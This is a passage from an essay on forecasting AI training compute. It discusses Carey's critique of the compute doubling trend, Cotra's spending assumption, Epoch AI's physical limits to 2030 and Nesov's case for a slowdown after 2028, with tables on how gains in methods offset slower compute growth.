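Ryan Carey replied within months, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, that such growth would soon become unaffordable. He estimated that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much people would spend and how fast computing got cheaper. Growth fell behind the trend even sooner. By the time of GPT-3 in 2020, the trend called for a training run with about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. By December 2026, the trend would have required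 a run costing about $1,100 trillion at today's chip prices, roughly ten times the world's yearly output.

But Carey's argument applied only to the 3.4-month doubling. Over the longer period, compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, which was enough to produce GPT-4. A forecaster who took the end of that doubling to mean the end of scaling would have failed to predict most of the progress that followed.

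### Cotra's spending assumption

The most detailed forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It is the main target of Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute training an AI that transforms the economy would take. She then asked when somebody could afford that much compute, given cheaper hardware, better methods and a growing willingness to spend.

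Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double roughly every two years until it reached about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in the early 2040s. After that, it would grow no faster than the economy. Cotra reasoned that an AI trained at that cost would be worth far more than the training run, so developers would pay for it if they believed they could build it.

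The assumption was close for a single run. Renting the compute used for Grok 4 would cost about $700 million. But developers spend most of their computing money on other things. Renting the chips to train a Claude model that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP would cost under $140 million, while Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Serving customers, running experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning took much of the money that Cotra's model assigned to one very large run.

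Cotra's $1 billion is the price of one run, while the $400 billion that the cloud companies invested in 2025 buys equipment that will serve many companies for years, so comparing the two doesn't show that the assumption was 400 times too low. It does show that investors accepted the general idea behind the assumption much sooner than Cotra expected.

An error in the spending assumption also matters less than it seems. By Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's figures, improvements in hardware and methods together make each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in spending shifts the forecast by less than two years.

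### Limits to 2030

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI looked at the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* For each possible constraint, they estimated the largest training run it would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (middle estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
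| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays within the training process | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The last constraint resembles Amdahl's law. A network must finish one update before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass through its layers and between chips. Past some point, therefore, adding chips cannot make a run finish sooner.

Power was the tightest limit, but it would still allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Developers would have to increase compute about threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach that size. The estimates are very uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that anywhere from 2 to 45 gigawatts could be available for a run spread over many American data centres.

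They did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would cost about $280 billion at current rents. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's debt in 2026 offers some evidence that someone might, since it found lenders willing to finance tens of billions of dollars for a company with little track record. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected 183 gigawatts would also leave plenty of power for one run. But developers could train a model at that scale only by taking chips away from paying customers, and they may have no reason to if Kaplan is right that they can stay at the frontier below 10²⁶ FLOP.

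### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Compute has grown quickly mainly because spending has. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending must be growing about 2.9-fold a year. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, compute will grow much more slowly. A thousandfold increase takes five years if compute grows fourfold a year, but more than twenty if it grows 1.4-fold.

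In "Slowdown After 2028", a May 2025 post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov expected that funding could not sustain the pace of growth in compute beyond about 2029 unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Nesov also expected natural text to run short at around the same time. If the models of that period were still not good enough to transform the economy, the next comparable increase in compute might take until about 2050.

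The spending figures support the first step. If the five companies' capital spending kept doubling every year from $800 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2029, nearly a fifth of the American economy. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is far lower. Subtracting roughly $1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 leaves about $1.5 trillion a year until 2032, less than twice the 2026 level. The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same things, but even the largest investment boom in American history would involve much slower growth in spending than in the past two years.

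Nesov's condition about commercial success is harder to judge. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026, much faster than most people expected when Nesov wrote. A few more years of growth like that would let AI companies pay for a larger buildout from their own sales. This would only delay the slowdown unless AI also made the economy grow much faster, because revenue cannot outgrow the economy forever either.

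### When methods change what compute buys

These forecasts measure progress by the amount of compute, but better methods can achieve the same results with less compute. The table gives the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which includes these improvements, so a method that halves the compute needed counts as doubling the compute available.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
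|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 20.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.9 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

The slowdown adds more than 15 years if methods don't improve, but less than one year if better methods bring a tenfold gain each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress. The case for a long pause after 2028 therefore depends at least as much on how fast methods improve as on spending.

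Better methods could also change how much hardware AI developers want. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply, investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Nvidia's quarterly revenue later rose to record levels. Reasoning models had given developers a new use for compute that forecasts based only on pretraining did not include. A future method might instead reduce demand if adding chips stopped improving its results.

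It is also unclear whether methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing. The table uses the same rate of improvement in both columns, but researchers need compute to test ideas, and some of the best ideas have helped mainly at large scale. If methods slowed along with compute, a forecaster should move down the second column with caution. If the rate of improvement fell from tenfold to 1.5-fold a year, 2.6 years would become 9.3.

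AI that does research could have the opposite effect. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models may soon reach the company's threshold for a marked acceleration, at which one year brings as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024, though it says no existing model has reached it. OpenAI considers compute one of the limits on research and expects it may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. In that case, automated researchers would find better methods faster, but they would also compete for the chips needed to test those methods.
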